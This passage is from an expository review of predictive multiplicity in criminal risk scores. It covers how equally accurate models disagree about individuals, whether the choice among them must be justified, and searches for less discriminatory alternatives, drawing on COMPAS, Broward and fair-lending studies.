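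They therefore report a viable prediction range for each person, from the lowest to the highest probability that any good model assigns. They also adapt ambiguity and discrepancy to count a conflict only when the probability differs from the baseline model's by at least a chosen amount. To find the conflicts, they refit a logistic regression many times for each person, each time forcing that person's estimate up or down to a target such as 10 or 90 percent. If the refitted model's loss is within the tolerance, the target is a viable prediction.

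For rearrest in the COMPAS data, with a tolerance of 1 percent and a minimum difference of 20 percentage points, ambiguity was 51.4 percent and discrepancy 5.4 percent. For about half of the people, at least one good model changes the estimate by 20 points or more, but no single good model does so for more than about one person in nineteen. Ambiguity is higher because it can include changes made by a different model for each person, while discrepancy includes only the changes that one model can make together while remaining accurate.

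Ambiguity again varied by group, at 39 percent for African-American defendants, 49 percent for white defendants and 98 percent for Hispanic defendants. In simulated data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues also found more ambiguity in a minority group whose pattern differed from the majority's. A model's estimates for a few unusual people can change without raising its total loss much, whereas changing its estimates for a common profile affects many cases at once. In the study's real datasets, fewer than 10 percent of people with more than 20 exact duplicates were ambiguous.

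Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have a prediction that depended on the choice of model in Marx and colleagues' data on violent rearrest, but less likely here. In Cooper and colleagues' retraining experiment, non-white defendants, who included groups other than Black defendants, were as likely as white defendants to have such a prediction. An agency can't infer from any of these studies which group its own choice of model will affect most.

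Labels can also exaggerate disagreement. If one model puts a person's risk at 49 percent and another at 51 percent, a threshold of 50 percent turns a trivial difference into opposite labels. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, propose a measure that avoids this. For each person, it takes the predictions of all good models and finds how far they spread around a central prediction q. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The measure weights the models in whatever way makes the spread largest, so that

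capacity = 2^C, where C = max over weightings of [min over q of the average divergence from q].

For a yes-or-no outcome, the capacity is 1 if all good models give the same probability, and 2 if one puts the probability of reoffending at 0 percent and another at 100 percent. Estimates of 49 and 51 percent give a capacity of about 1.0002. Estimates of 9.3 and 40 percent give a higher capacity, about 1.07, even though only the first pair leads to conflicting labels.

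The measure ranks disagreements sensibly, but few judges would recognise 1.07 as a fourfold difference in estimated risk. The viable prediction range is easier to explain. Which kind of measure matters more depends on what the court sees. If it sees only "low" or "high", a person whose estimate is 49 percent under one model and 51 percent under another has a real complaint, even though the difference is small.

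### Why the figures differ so much

Several of these studies use Broward data, yet their results range from 5 to 54 percent. In the table, the linear models come from Marx and colleagues, the probability estimates from Watson-Daniels and colleagues, and the retrained models from Cooper and colleagues.

| Models compared | What counts as a conflict | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| All linear models within 1 point of the lowest error | At least one model changes the label | 44% |
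| All linear models within 1 point of the lowest error | The most different single model changes the label | 17% |
| 1,100 penalised logistic regressions | At least one model changes the label | 10% |
| 1,100 penalised logistic regressions | The most different single model changes the label | 7% |
| Logistic regressions within 1 percent of the best | At least one model moves the probability by 20 points | 51% |
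| Logistic regressions within 1 percent of the best | The most different single model moves it by 20 points | 5% |
| 101 retrained random forests | Self-consistency below 0.75 | 54% |
| 101 retrained logistic regressions | Self-consistency below 0.75 | 23% |

The choice of measure alone explains much of the range. Ambiguity cannot be lower than discrepancy, and among the logistic regressions that estimate probabilities it is almost ten times as high.

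The method used to search for competing models affects the count almost as much. Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 logistic regressions that differ only in the penalties that keep their weights small. All are linear models, yet they reveal less than a quarter of the ambiguity that integer programming finds. Marx and colleagues conclude that such a quick check can detect disagreement but cannot rule it out.

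A small collection of models can find much more of the ambiguity if the analyst varies more than one thing. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes reporting a conflict ratio for each person under the EU's AI law. It varied both the training data and the model's settings, and its small sets of models showed nearly as much ambiguity as about two million trees from TreeFARMS. Singh and Castillo note that arbitrary predictions can come from the training data or the learning procedure as well as from the choice of model within a Rashomon set.

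Widening the tolerance can only add models, so it can never lower the ambiguity of a given class, but it may soon stop raising it. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which ambiguity reached about 50 percent in some settings and then levelled off at moderate tolerances, presumably because the additional models changed the labels of people who were already ambiguous. The number of good models was also a poor guide to disagreement. On tabular data, the largest sets came from shuffling the order of the training cases and from dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training, but these sets did not have the highest ambiguity.

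Adding requirements beyond accuracy can either increase or reduce agreement among models. Singh and Castillo, who imposed several, found high agreement among their models for Catalonia. But a requirement may still leave many models to choose from. Marx and colleagues searched the COMPAS set for models with the smallest difference in accuracy between African-American defendants and everyone else, and 102 models came within 1 percent of the best result. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research in which fairness requirements made predictions for individuals more arbitrary. One possible reason is that there are often many different sets of people whose labels a designer could change to equalise two groups' error rates. The paper also cites evidence that how analysts prepare the data affects the number of good models and how much they differ.

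The decision threshold also matters, because a small change in a model can reverse a label only when the estimate is close to the threshold. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found high ambiguity near a risk of 50 percent in every dataset they studied. In a breast cancer screening dataset, the ambiguous cases included everyone with an estimated risk between 45 and 55 percent. Many rearrest estimates lie in the middle of the scale, so if the threshold is there too, many defendants' labels depend on the choice of model. An agency could reduce the number of conflicting labels by moving the threshold away from most estimates. But this would also change how many people the score labels high risk, and the agency should choose the threshold based on the balance between wrongly flagged defendants and missed reoffenders.

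## Whether a choice between equally accurate models must be justified

Suppose a county's risk score weights youth heavily and rates a 22-year-old with one prior offence high risk. An equally accurate score gives more weight to prior offences and would have rated the same person low risk. County staff entered the record correctly, and nobody yet knows which rating is right. Scholars disagree about whether this defendant has a legitimate complaint and, if so, what the county owes the defendant in response.

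### The case that nothing has gone wrong

Any score with a cutoff puts some people just above it and others just below. Singh and Castillo found that their models for Catalonia had considerably different weights but disagreed mainly about people close to the threshold. If the 22-year-old is a borderline case, a small change to the model or the threshold would have reversed the label, but any model the county might have used would have put somebody in that position. More careful work would not prevent this, because multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite, according to research cited in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024). People could make the same complaint against every possible model, so it is not a reason to reject this one.

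The legal scholar Pauline Kim adds that nobody is entitled to have one model chosen over an equally accurate one. Kim is discussing employers who switch models to reduce racial disparities, and argues that a candidate who would have been hired under the old model has lost nothing they had a right to. By the same reasoning, the 22-year-old had no right to the other score.

Human decisions also vary. Two judges may label the same facts differently, while a fixed model always gives them the same label. Creel and Hellman (2022) point out in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that one piece of software can replace thousands of people who each had their own criteria, some good, some biased and some merely arbitrary. A hiring manager might, for example, interview only candidates with purple shoelaces. Being assigned to a model by chance may seem minor compared with being assigned to a judge by chance.

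But risk scores seldom replace judges. A judge usually sees the score and then decides, so any variation between models adds to the variation between judges. A judge can also be asked for reasons, which a higher court can review. Watson-Daniels and colleagues showed that equally good models can give the same person very different probabilities, so not all disputed cases are borderline.

### Choosing a model as a policy decision

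*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) argues that the county owes the defendant a reason for using the model it chose. If one model were clearly the most accurate, the county could say that it had used the best available forecast. When several models are equally accurate, accuracy explains why the county rejected worse models but not why it chose this one. Black and colleagues accept Kim's point that accuracy entitles nobody to a particular prediction, and add that it doesn't require anyone to receive an unfavorable one.

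A choice can be called arbitrary if nobody thought about it, perhaps because nobody knew there was a choice. A developer who trains one model, checks its accuracy and delivers it has chosen arbitrarily in this sense. A deliberate lottery between models is different, because somebody has to decide to use chance and can defend that decision.

In the example, the choice of score determines how heavily youth counts against a defendant. Some people think a young offender deserves more leniency, and others think the court should give priority to the higher risk. Accuracy cannot settle this disagreement, because the scores are equally accurate. A developer who picks the first score decides the question for the whole county, often without realising it and without the authority to do so.

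Black and colleagues prove that models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor, provided that outcomes are more predictable than a coin flip. Better forecasting could therefore remove the choice in principle, but real models are far from the best possible predictor, and more flexible methods often vary more from one training run to the next. The condition also matters for recidivism, because when a person's chance of rearrest is exactly even, predicting rearrest is as accurate as predicting no rearrest. Even perfect knowledge of the odds would then leave the choice open.

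The complaint is stronger when many good models disagree with the one in use. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show why in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose a developer's usual process produces 100 equally well-supported models, of which 70 rate a defendant high risk and 30 low risk. If the defendant's true risk, given the recorded facts, is above the cutoff, 30 models give the wrong label. Otherwise, 70 do. A model drawn at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of giving a label that the facts do not support.

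This reasoning assumes that the record is accurate and that the county's model is no better than the others. "Wrong" here means wrong about the person's risk, not about whether the person later reoffends. The argument is of little help to someone whose label would change under only one model in a thousand, though that person counts fully toward ambiguity.

Black and colleagues propose that developers write down what an acceptable model must do beyond being accurate, and why. They call these requirements a meta-rule. Their example for loans requires more than 95 percent accuracy, inputs only from recent banking activity, and nearly equal true positive rates (the share of people with the outcome whom the model correctly identifies) across demographic groups. A county might require a risk score to come within two points of the best balanced accuracy, give no weight to age at first arrest, and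 have similar false positive rates for Black and white defendants.

The requirements should specify the result the developer wants, such as smaller racial disparities. Removing an input such as nonviolent arrests may not achieve that result, because other inputs can replace it and leave the predictions almost unchanged. The record should also include how much money, data and staff time the developer had, so that an outsider can judge whether the search for alternatives was reasonable.

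A meta-rule lets the 22-year-old defendant dispute the county's reason for choosing a score. If the county chose the first score because it had smaller racial disparities, the defendant can ask whether they were smaller and whether another score would have had equally small disparities while giving less weight to youth. The rule doesn't guarantee the defendant a different label, and several models with conflicting predictions may satisfy it.

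### What a single score hides

A defendant who sees only one score cannot know that an equally accurate model would have given a different one. Explaining the score doesn't solve this. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three common methods of explaining a model's predictions. They show that, even combined with sound intuitions about how the model should behave, these methods can reveal at most that the model is wrong somewhere near the person's case, which is not enough to overturn the decision. They therefore want people to be told how much equally well-supported models disagree about their case.

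Prisoners in Catalonia are in an even harder position because, as Singh and Castillo point out, the scoring rule is usually hidden from them and from the staff who assess them. A prisoner who suspects that another valid model would have given a lower score has neither the rule nor the data needed to show it.

A judge who receives only the label "high risk" may take it as a fact about the defendant. But the same label can apply to someone whom every good model rates high risk and to someone on whom the models are evenly split. If the county had reported the split, the judge could have given the label less weight in the second case. The judge also can't see that the score already counts youth heavily, so he or she may count it again.

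The public can't tell who made the choice. It may have been a vendor, an agency's procurement staff or a programmer who kept the default settings, and the reason may have been cost, convenience or a wish to preserve a particular result. Black and colleagues warn that multiplicity can help conceal discrimination. They cite two credit models that make identical predictions, although an explanation of one is based on gender and an explanation of the other on income and tax payments. A developer who wants those predictions can make them look harmless by presenting the second model.

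### When the same model is used everywhere

Creel and Hellman reject the idea that a single arbitrary decision wrongs the person it affects. A model applies the same rule to everybody, so its decisions can't be arbitrary in the sense of following no rule. They argue that "arbitrary" most plausibly means that a decision serves the decider's own aims badly, as when a lender's model turns away people who would have repaid. But a lender has no duty to applicants to pursue its own profit efficiently. If it refuses an applicant on racial grounds, the racial discrimination wrongs the applicant, whether or not the refusal was arbitrary.

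They worry about exclusion on a large scale. Suppose the few graduates of Williams College in a set of loan records all happened to default, and a model learned to reject Williams graduates. If one lender uses the model, a rejected graduate can go to another. If every lender uses it, the graduate can't borrow at all. Competition among vendors won't necessarily prevent this, because models trained on the same records can learn the same accidental pattern.

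Systematic exclusion needs a justification even when the model serves the lender well, and an arbitrary model provides none. Creel and Hellman illustrate the problem with 1,000 job applicants, ten of whom are well qualified. One model selects all of the ten except Juan, and another selects all except Alice. Each makes one mistake, so an employer has no reason of its own to prefer either. If every employer buys the first model, Juan never gets an interview. Creel and Hellman suggest choosing between such models at random for each decision, so that no one is always shut out.

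The two sides disagree partly because they use the word "arbitrary" differently. Black and colleagues would call an accurate model arbitrary if its developer chose it without thinking, but Creel and Hellman would not, because the model serves its purpose. The two sides also draw different lessons from the same facts. In a study of 500,000 credit files, 29 percent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three American credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took this as a sign of arbitrary assessment. But the differences also mean that someone with a low score at one bureau may have a better one at another.

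Creel and Hellman claim that isolated arbitrary decisions wrong nobody, but they exempt criminal courts, where they say the interests at stake create duties of accuracy. That doesn't quite help the 22-year-old, because either score would meet such a duty equally well. Their worry about exclusion helps more. A rejected borrower can try another lender, but a defendant can't take the case to another court, so even a score that only one county uses leaves its defendants without an alternative. The same score can also affect a person at several points in the system, since jails, supervision agencies and parole boards all use COMPAS. An agency that uses one model at several stages may repeat the same mistake at each.

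### Why scarce places limit the benefits

If exclusion is the main problem, using a variety of equally accurate models might solve it. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, doubt that this works when there are fewer places than qualified people. Suppose ten prisoners apply for five places on a treatment programme, and six of them would benefit. All lists that include four of those six and one of the other four are equally good. There are 15 ways to choose the four and 4 ways to choose the one, so there are 60 such lists. Jain and colleagues call this allocation multiplicity. With 100 applicants, 25 places and 50 qualified people, about 2 × 10^19 lists include exactly 21 qualified people.

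Equally accurate models may produce only a few of these lists. Two models can assign different probabilities and still rank the same people at the top, so an agency that always fills its places from the top will choose the same people under either model. All the models may also underrate the same qualified person if they were trained on the same incomplete records.

Jain and colleagues tested this with partly synthetic hospital records. In each simulation, a hospital chose which of 1,000 patients would get extra care. In the setting shown in the table, the programme had room for 250 patients, and 32 percent of the 1,000 were qualified, meaning they would have at least two chronic illnesses the following year. The researchers produced sets of similarly accurate models in four ways and used each model to select the 250 patients with the highest predicted need. About 87 percent of the selected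 patients were qualified. The last row of the table describes all possible lists of patients that would have done equally well.

| What varied between models | Models | Different lists | Chance that two lists agree about a patient | Lowest illness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,674 | 502 | 95% | 1.12 |
| Training cases | 997 | 997 | 97% | 1.12 |
| Order of training cases | 959 | 75 | 99% | 1.19 |
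| Small changes to a trained network | 999 | 54 | 99% | 1.18 |
| All equally good lists | | | 80% | 0.86 |

The illness ratio compares the average number of chronic illnesses among selected Black and selected white patients. A ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. None of the models brought it down to 1, although some equally good lists did. Depending on the method, between 15 and 30 percent of qualified patients were on none of the lists that the models produced, so choosing one of these models at random would not have given them any chance of a place.

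The experiment shows that many models can differ very little in their decisions. The comparison with all equally good lists is less useful to an agency, because nobody can identify those lists until the outcomes are known. A list drawn at random from them would include a given qualified patient about 68 percent of the time and a given unqualified one about 5 percent of the time, but no hospital could hold such a lottery without knowing who was qualified. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that current information may not be enough to find the lists, and see this as a reason to collect more.

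They also found that the 10,000 lists with the best predicted results all did about equally well, within 0.01 of one another on average. This supports some use of chance near the cutoff, but it provides little evidence about patients whom the models rank low, because swapping one of the 100 patients just above the cutoff for one of the 100 just below it would alone produce 10,000 lists.

These limits apply directly to places on a treatment programme or in a low-security unit, but less directly to bail, where a court can usually release everyone it considers low risk.

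### Whether the difference reaches the decision

The choice of model harms the 22-year-old only if the label affects what the judge does. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026) tested this kind of effect at a selective American university. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the same inputs, one trained on one year of past applications and the other on two. In a random pair of past applicants, one admitted and one rejected, the first model ranked the admitted applicant higher 86.9 percent of the time and the second 87.8 percent.

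Each model gave applicants a score from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 admissions round. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which score the admissions officers would see, and the officers didn't know which model it came from.

Among applicants whose scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4 percent when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. The gap of 0.42 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.1, so the experiment did not detect an average effect. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw. But the interval includes an effect of one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, since the university admitted only about 4 percent of these applicants.

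The results for larger differences between the scores are also less reassuring than Lee and colleagues suggest. They report no consistent pattern, but their table reverses the sign of the effect for applicants who got their higher score from the first model. For example, when the first model's score was three points higher, the university admitted 5.3 percent of applicants whose higher score was shown and 1.6 percent of those whose lower score was shown, but the table lists this as a negative effect.

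When the figures for differences of two to six points are combined, with the signs corrected, showing the higher score raises the admission rate from about 3.1 to 4.2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase is 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. This is only suggestive, because the researchers did not plan the comparison in advance and the effect is negative for differences of exactly five points. They also report no positive effect among applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model. Still, the experiment does not show that large differences between equally accurate models leave decisions unchanged.

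The result is even harder to apply to judges. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and no score led to automatic admission or rejection. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters. The experiment can't distinguish whether they gave the score little weight or relied on it but ignored small differences. A risk level can have more formal consequences. New York's parole board, for instance, has to explain a decision that departs from the COMPAS score.

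Lee and colleagues also summarise research on how courts use risk scores, which has produced mixed results. After Virginia introduced risk scores for felony sentencing, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But they were lenient towards young defendants with high scores, and used the scores less over time. In Kentucky, judges more often overrode a score-based recommendation and imposed harsher bond conditions when the defendant was Black than when a comparable defendant was white. A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment found that giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions.

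None of these studies randomly gave judges one of two equally accurate scores. But where a higher score leads to a longer sentence, as in Virginia, switching to a model that scores defendants differently will probably change some sentences. If judges ignore the score, the choice of model matters much less, but the county then has little reason to use a score.

### Disagreement as a reason not to predict

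Some critics would have the county stop basing such decisions on predictions. When good models split evenly over a person, the available records do not show which label is right. In the Broward cases on which Marx and colleagues' two models disagreed, even the best model was right only slightly more than half the time. A court would not openly detain someone on the toss of a slightly weighted coin, and on this view it should not detain someone on a prediction that is no more reliable.

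Angelina Wang and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues summarise, make the broader argument that it is presumptively illegitimate to base consequential decisions on optimised predictions about individuals. They point to recurring flaws that can be present even when every model agrees. The predicted outcome may differ from what the decision-maker cares about, the population may change, people may be unable to contest a prediction, and some may learn to game the system.

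Disagreement among equally accurate models is at most a reason to doubt the predictions on which they differ. In Singh and Castillo's test data, about 70 percent of people received the same label from all 78 models, so multiplicity is no reason to discard those predictions. Where the labels differ, the models' risk estimates may still be nearly the same, and a judge would then learn more from the estimate than from either label.

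Officials may still have to predict behaviour if the model is removed. Spanish law requires a final report on a prisoner's likely future behaviour, which officials consider when they decide on conditional release. Without a score, prison staff would have to make that forecast themselves, and Singh and Castillo cite evidence that experts and laypeople tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending. A county can avoid forecasts only by changing the decision rule, for example by releasing everyone charged with certain minor offences until trial. The case for such a rule is strongest where good models often disagree and a wrong label would keep someone in jail.

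## Searching for an equally accurate model with smaller group disparities

A county that keeps using a risk score can still choose among equally accurate models, and it may prefer one that treats racial groups more evenly. A model is called less discriminatory if it is about as accurate as the one in use but has smaller disparities between groups. Equally accurate models often label different people high risk, so a less discriminatory model may well exist, and an agency can search for one.

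### The search as a procedure

The agency first fixes the tolerance ε. It then chooses a measure of disparity, D, such as the difference between two groups' false positive rates, and looks for the model h that

minimises |D(h)| subject to L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε.

Finally, it measures the disparity and the loss again on people whose records it did not use in the search.

In the earlier example, where race and prior offences are the only inputs, the agency can use such a search to reduce the gap between the two groups' average scores by almost a third while increasing the loss by 1 percent. The most accurate linear model has a loss of 0.834 and a gap of 0.60. Among the linear models whose loss is at most 1 percent higher, the one with the smallest gap has a weight of 0.002 on race and 0.344 on prior offences, and its gap is 0.42.

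The first reductions in the gap add the least loss. In this example, the extra loss is a quarter of the square of the reduction, so reducing the gap by 0.18 adds about 0.008 to the loss, while removing all 0.60 adds 0.09. Any smooth loss is nearly flat around its lowest point, so a small tolerance for extra loss can allow a large reduction in the gap.

### Why the disparity measure comes first

An agency usually can't equalise every kind of error at once. Let p be a group's base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of its high-risk labels that prove right. FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates. Correct high-risk labels make up a share p(1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong ones by the share of people who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives

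FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR).

Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had proved a related conflict for risk probabilities in 2016. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model produces no false positives or never correctly labels anyone high risk.

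The table shows three ways of making two of the measures equal, using the base rates in ProPublica's two-year file: 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. The file overstates rearrest, so these rates only illustrate the arithmetic.

| What the agency equalises | Measure that then differs | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV at 60% and FNR at 35% | False positive rate | 45% | 28% |
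| FPR at 28% and FNR at 35% | Share of high-risk labels that prove right | 71% | 60% |
| PPV at 60% and FPR at 28% | False negative rate | 60% | 35% |

Under the first option, Black defendants who would not reoffend are labeled high-risk more often. Under the second, the same label means a higher chance of rearrest for a Black defendant than for a white one. The third fails to flag far more of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend. The agency has to decide which of these differences is most acceptable, and searching for the smallest gap on one measure may widen the gap on another.

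An analyst should choose the measure of group disparity before seeing the candidate models. With thousands of candidates and several measures, an analyst who waits can usually find a measure on which a favoured model looks good.

### Racial gaps among good models for Broward County

Most methods for building fair models fix an acceptable disparity and look for the most accurate model that meets it. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) instead limits the model's loss and looks for the smallest disparity within that limit, because an institution may find it easier to say how much accuracy it can give up than how large a gap it can accept. The algorithm finds the model with the lowest sum of disparity and weighted loss. It then raises the weight if the model's loss exceeds the limit, lowers it if the loss is below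 the limit, and repeats.

Coston and colleagues applied this to ProPublica's data, using logistic regressions based only on a defendant's age and number of prior offences. The models' training loss could be up to 1 percent worse than that of COMPAS, so the benchmark was the score in use rather than the best possible model. They searched for the models with the smallest and largest gaps in average predicted risk between Black and white defendants, then measured those gaps on the half of the data they had set aside. The table gives the gaps, with risk on a scale from 0 to 1 and positive numbers meaning higher predictions for Black defendants.

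| People compared | Smallest gap | Largest gap | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Defendants who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Defendants who did not reoffend | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS has a larger gap than any of the good models on all three measures. Among people who did not reoffend, its gap is about four times the smallest gap among the good models. Coston and colleagues conclude that accuracy can't justify COMPAS's disparities, because simple models are about as accurate and have smaller disparities. The comparison with the smallest gaps strongly supports this conclusion. Among people who reoffended, it is less certain that COMPAS has a larger gap than even the most unequal good model, because the difference of 0.031 is not much larger than the standard errors of 0.012 and 0.016.

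The smallest gaps in the last two rows are above zero, so among these models the agency could reduce the gap for people who did not reoffend but could not remove it without exceeding the tolerance. Coston and colleagues describe this as a higher false positive rate for Black defendants under every good model. Strictly, the table compares average predictions, not labels. It also covers only models based on age and priors, so another kind of model might do better.

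The range in the first row includes zero, so the method can reach a gap of exactly zero by mixing models. If the agency used the model with a gap of −0.060 for a random two-thirds of defendants and the one with a gap of 0.120 for the rest, the average gap would be zero. The average loss would stay within the limit because each model's loss does. But two defendants with the same age and record could then get different scores by chance, which may be harder to defend in court than a small gap.

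### When some outcomes are missing

The Broward result does not cover people who stayed in jail, because ProPublica's file leaves them out. Coston and colleagues acknowledge this but did not try to correct for it, although they developed a correction for such missing outcomes and tested it on loan data.

A bank learns whether an applicant defaults only if it funds the loan. To correct for the missing outcomes, the method first fits a model of default to the funded applicants. It then uses the model's estimates to fill in outcomes for unfunded applicants, or to replace the outcomes for all applicants, and runs the search on the completed data. This works if funded and unfunded applicants with the same recorded facts are equally likely to default, and if applicants with any given set of recorded facts have some chance of getting a loan.

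The test used 7,414 applications for personal loans from new customers of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded 44.9 percent of them, and 2 percent of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers looked for models with a smaller gap in predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants. With the correction, the search found models that had a smaller gap and ranked applicants by risk about as well as the most accurate models. Judging the same models only on funded applicants made every model's gap look smaller than it was, and it also made the models trained without the correction look more accurate.

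An agency that evaluates a bail score only on the people judges released could make the same mistake and think its score is fairer than it is. The experiment doesn't show that the correction would fix this. Nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have defaulted, so Coston and colleagues simulated both the funding decisions and the defaults from the recorded facts alone. The simulated data therefore satisfy the correction's main assumption by design, but judges' decisions to detain people may not.

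### Why a randomly chosen model is rarely the fairest

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* tests whether picking any good model is enough when good models differ in their disparities. It compares random members of the set of good models with the fairest one. The set contains every possible labelling of the people in a file that stays within the tolerance.

If a person's estimated chance of reoffending is p, switching from the likelier label to the other one adds |2p − 1| expected mistakes. This number is small when p is close to 50 percent, and is 0.04 for someone at 52 percent. To narrow the gap between the groups in the share labelled high risk, the algorithm starts with the switches that add the fewest expected mistakes. It switches labels from high to low in the group with the larger share labelled high risk, and from low to high in the other.

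Suppose a file contains 500 Black and 500 white defendants, and the most accurate model labels 50 percent of the Black defendants and 30 percent of the white defendants high risk. Relabeling 50 Black defendants as low risk and 50 white defendants as high risk closes the gap. If the estimated risks of those 50 Black defendants are spread evenly between 50 and 54 percent, and those of the 50 white defendants between 46 and 50 percent, each switch adds 0.04 mistakes on average. Closing the gap of 20 percentage points therefore adds an average of four mistakes among 1,000 people.

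The results on real data are similar in size. In a German credit dataset and an American health dataset, the algorithm eliminated the gap in positive predictions while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy. In Adult, a dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, it lost slightly more than two points. Models chosen at random from the set fell far short of these reductions at the same tolerance.

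The paper's formula for how often random models switch a person's label explains why. In a large file, the chance is

q = 1/(1 + e^(C|2p − 1|)),

where C depends on the tolerance and the dataset. It depends on how uncertain the person's outcome is and not on the person's group. Random models therefore switch uncertain cases in both groups and in both directions, and most of the effects on the gap cancel out. The larger the file, the more complete the cancellation, so even a long series of random draws will contain few unusually fair models.

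Drawing many models and keeping the fairest can still help in small datasets. At a tolerance of two points, the fairest of 40 random models in the German data, which cover 1,000 people, would typically have a gap 46 percent smaller than the most accurate model's. In the health data, which cover more than 184,000 people, random draws from the full set helped little, though draws from logistic regressions helped more.

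The paper advises companies to set the tolerance as high as they can accept, because the number of candidate models grows quickly with it. In the German data, raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 2 points increases the number from 5 × 10^65 to 6 × 10^119. But nearly all of the added models lose about the full 2 points, so a company that picks one at random should expect that loss. The added models are also of little use to an agency that searches directly for a smaller disparity, since the algorithm had already closed the gap in the German data at a tolerance of 0.4 points.

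Closing the gap can also change a larger share of one group's labels than the other's. In the German data, the fairest model changed the labels of 11.6 percent of women and 3.3 percent of men, while random models changed those of 6.2 percent of women and 5.1 percent of men. Women are the smaller group, so each changed label shifts their average more.

### Searching with an integer program

The German result comes from letting the analyst set each person's label separately. A court will normally want one formula for everybody, such as a weighted sum of inputs with a cutoff. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, use an integer program to search among such formulas. The solver minimises a disparity, such as the largest gap in false negative rates between groups, while keeping the overall false negative and false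 positive rates within separate limits.

The separate limits on wrongful high-risk labels and missed reoffenders matter because models with the same overall accuracy can make different numbers of each mistake. A score that replaced 50 wrongful high-risk labels with 50 missed reoffenders would meet a limit on total errors, even if the agency regarded missing a reoffender as much worse.

An integer program can also show that no better linear model exists within the limits. As the solver searches for better weights, it keeps a lower bound on the disparity that any weights could achieve. Once that bound equals the smallest disparity found, no allowed weights can do better on that dataset. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) therefore describes the method as conclusive whether or not it finds an alternative.

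That certainty applies only to linear models, the chosen inputs and the people in the dataset. It also requires the solver to finish, and Singh and Castillo's solver did not finish when they ran a similar search on Catalan prison records.

### Gains that vanish on new data

A model can have a small gap on one set of records by luck. Suppose an agency trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and each measurement is typically off by two points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 100 measured gaps will be about 5 points. An agency that chooses that model will think it has halved the disparity, but the gap on new defendants will still be about 10 points. Testing all the models on the same people makes their errors more alike, so the lowest measured gap will be closer to the true one, but it will still tend to be too low.

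Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, tested how much of the reduction in disparity holds on new data. They retrained the same kind of model with different random samples or seeds, drew 100 of the resulting models at random, and chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one part of the data. They then compared it with the average of the 100 on a second part, and repeated this 2,000 times. In the table, utility rises with correct positive predictions and falls with false ones. The last column shows how often the chosen model also had the smallest gap on the second part.

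| Dataset and model | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility | Smallest gap again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −4.5* | −0.011 | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression | −1.7* | −0.019* | 64% |
| Adult, random forest (resampled) | −1.0* | +0.012* | 37% |
| Adult, random forest (new seeds) | −0.6* | +0.013* | 30% |
| German, decision tree | −0.2 | −0.001 | 1.1% |
| German, logistic regression | −1.4 | −0.006 | 1.8% |
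| German, random forest (resampled) | −0.6 | +0.003 | 1.3% |
| German, random forest (new seeds) | +0.2 | −0.003 | 0.4% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. On Adult, every search reduced the gap on new data, and the searches with random forests also improved utility. On the German data, none of the reductions was significant. A random pick would find the best of 100 models 1 percent of the time, and the searches did hardly better. The German result is unsurprising because the dataset is much smaller and had little disparity to begin with, but many counties also have small datasets.

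The German results are also a reason to be cautious about the large gains that *Be Intentional About Fairness!* reports. That paper measures gaps with estimated probabilities instead of recorded outcomes, which reduces some of the effect of chance, and its method worked on separate parts of the Adult dataset. But it warns that the fairer models may be neither accurate nor useful if there is too little data to estimate those probabilities well.

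Even a successful search will often reject the model that later proves fairest. On the Adult dataset, this happened in 27 to 70 percent of the searches, depending on the method. Laufer and colleagues therefore oppose punishing a firm merely because it considered and rejected such a model. Someone who knows how people later behaved can almost always find a fairer alternative. A more reasonable test is whether the developer chose well with the data available at the time, and whether the people in those data resembled the people the score would assess.

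### What a failed search can prove

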